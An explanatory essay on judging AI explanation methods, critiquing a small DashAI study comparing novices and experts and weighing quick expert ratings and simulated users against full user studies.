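### What a study of 20 people can show

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten machine-learning novices with ten experts, all using DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. DashAI offered three kinds of explanation: Kernel SHAP, partial dependence plots, and permutation importance, which ranks features by how much shuffling their values lowers the model's performance. Half of each group worked through the explanations one at a time, and the other half generated all three together.

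Abarca and colleagues report that novices rated the explanations more positively, while experts were more critical of their completeness and level of detail. To compare the groups, the researchers divided people into those above and below the median satisfaction score. The p-value was 0.082, so a difference at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if novices and experts did not really differ, and the usual threshold is 5%.

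A p-value of 0.082 would result if seven of the ten novices and three of the ten experts had scored above the median. The groups would then differ by 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 40 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 0 to 80 points. If one fewer novice and one more expert had scored above the median, the p-value would have been about 0.37. A study with ten people per group has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a questionnaire.

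People filled in the satisfaction questionnaire once, for all three methods together, so the study can't test whether novices and experts differ more over SHAP than over the other two. More participants would not have been enough to show which method suits which group. The trust questionnaire also had low internal consistency (0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.7), which means the answers to its questions did not go together well.

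The study counted a task as successful if the explanation appeared on the screen and the participant interpreted it aloud. All participants succeeded with permutation importance, 90% with partial dependence plots and 80% with SHAP. The published criterion doesn't require the interpretation to be right, and participants had just watched a video on how to read the charts.

Small studies are better at finding problems than at comparing groups. If a few people get stuck on the SHAP screen, the developers of DashAI have good reason to look at it, whatever the p-value. They can also use the experts' complaints about missing detail to help decide what to add. Estimating how much more critical experts are than novices would take a much larger study.

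### The case for quick judgements

A researcher can fill in a table of ratings in an afternoon. Testing three methods with three groups means recruiting people for nine combinations, and doctors and loan officers are expensive to recruit. The ratings are informed opinion, which is a better basis for choosing the methods to test than picking at random. When a team lacks the resources for a full evaluation, Liao and colleagues suggest concentrating on the criteria that matter most in the situation and using simplified measures of them.

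Raters can also take account of circumstances that a standard test ignores. In the 2022 survey by Liao and colleagues, the importance of each criterion depended on what people were using the explanation for. Faithfulness was the clear priority for auditing a model, but people getting to know a system and its abilities put ease of understanding slightly ahead of faithfulness. One specialist said that leaving out details could help beginners. The field of application, such as lending or medicine, made no detectable difference, although only about seven specialists considered each field.

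The same survey is a reason to be cautious when specialists speak for other people. The specialists gave personalisation an average of 3.14 out of 5, while the investors gave it 3.88. The specialists thought interactivity was the most important criterion for someone deciding whether to follow a recommendation, but the investors ranked it seventh. Liao and colleagues warn that both groups were judging imagined situations, and that their ratings may not match how people behave.

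These limits matter less if the ratings are only used to draw up a shortlist. A mistake then results in one wasted test or one missed candidate, rather than a loan applicant spending a year saving towards the wrong goal. Simulated users can make the shortlist more reliable with little extra work. The program that Chen and colleagues used in 2022 needed only four training examples to identify the method that also best helped people judge the effect of a change.

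A bank choosing an explanation for its applicants can use the lay users' column to pick two candidate explanations, then ask a sample of applicants whether savings alone would have been enough. It can do this without comparing applicants with developers. It needs to compare groups only for other decisions, such as whether to spend its training budget on loan officers or on clearer letters to customers. For those, it would have to ask both groups the same question.
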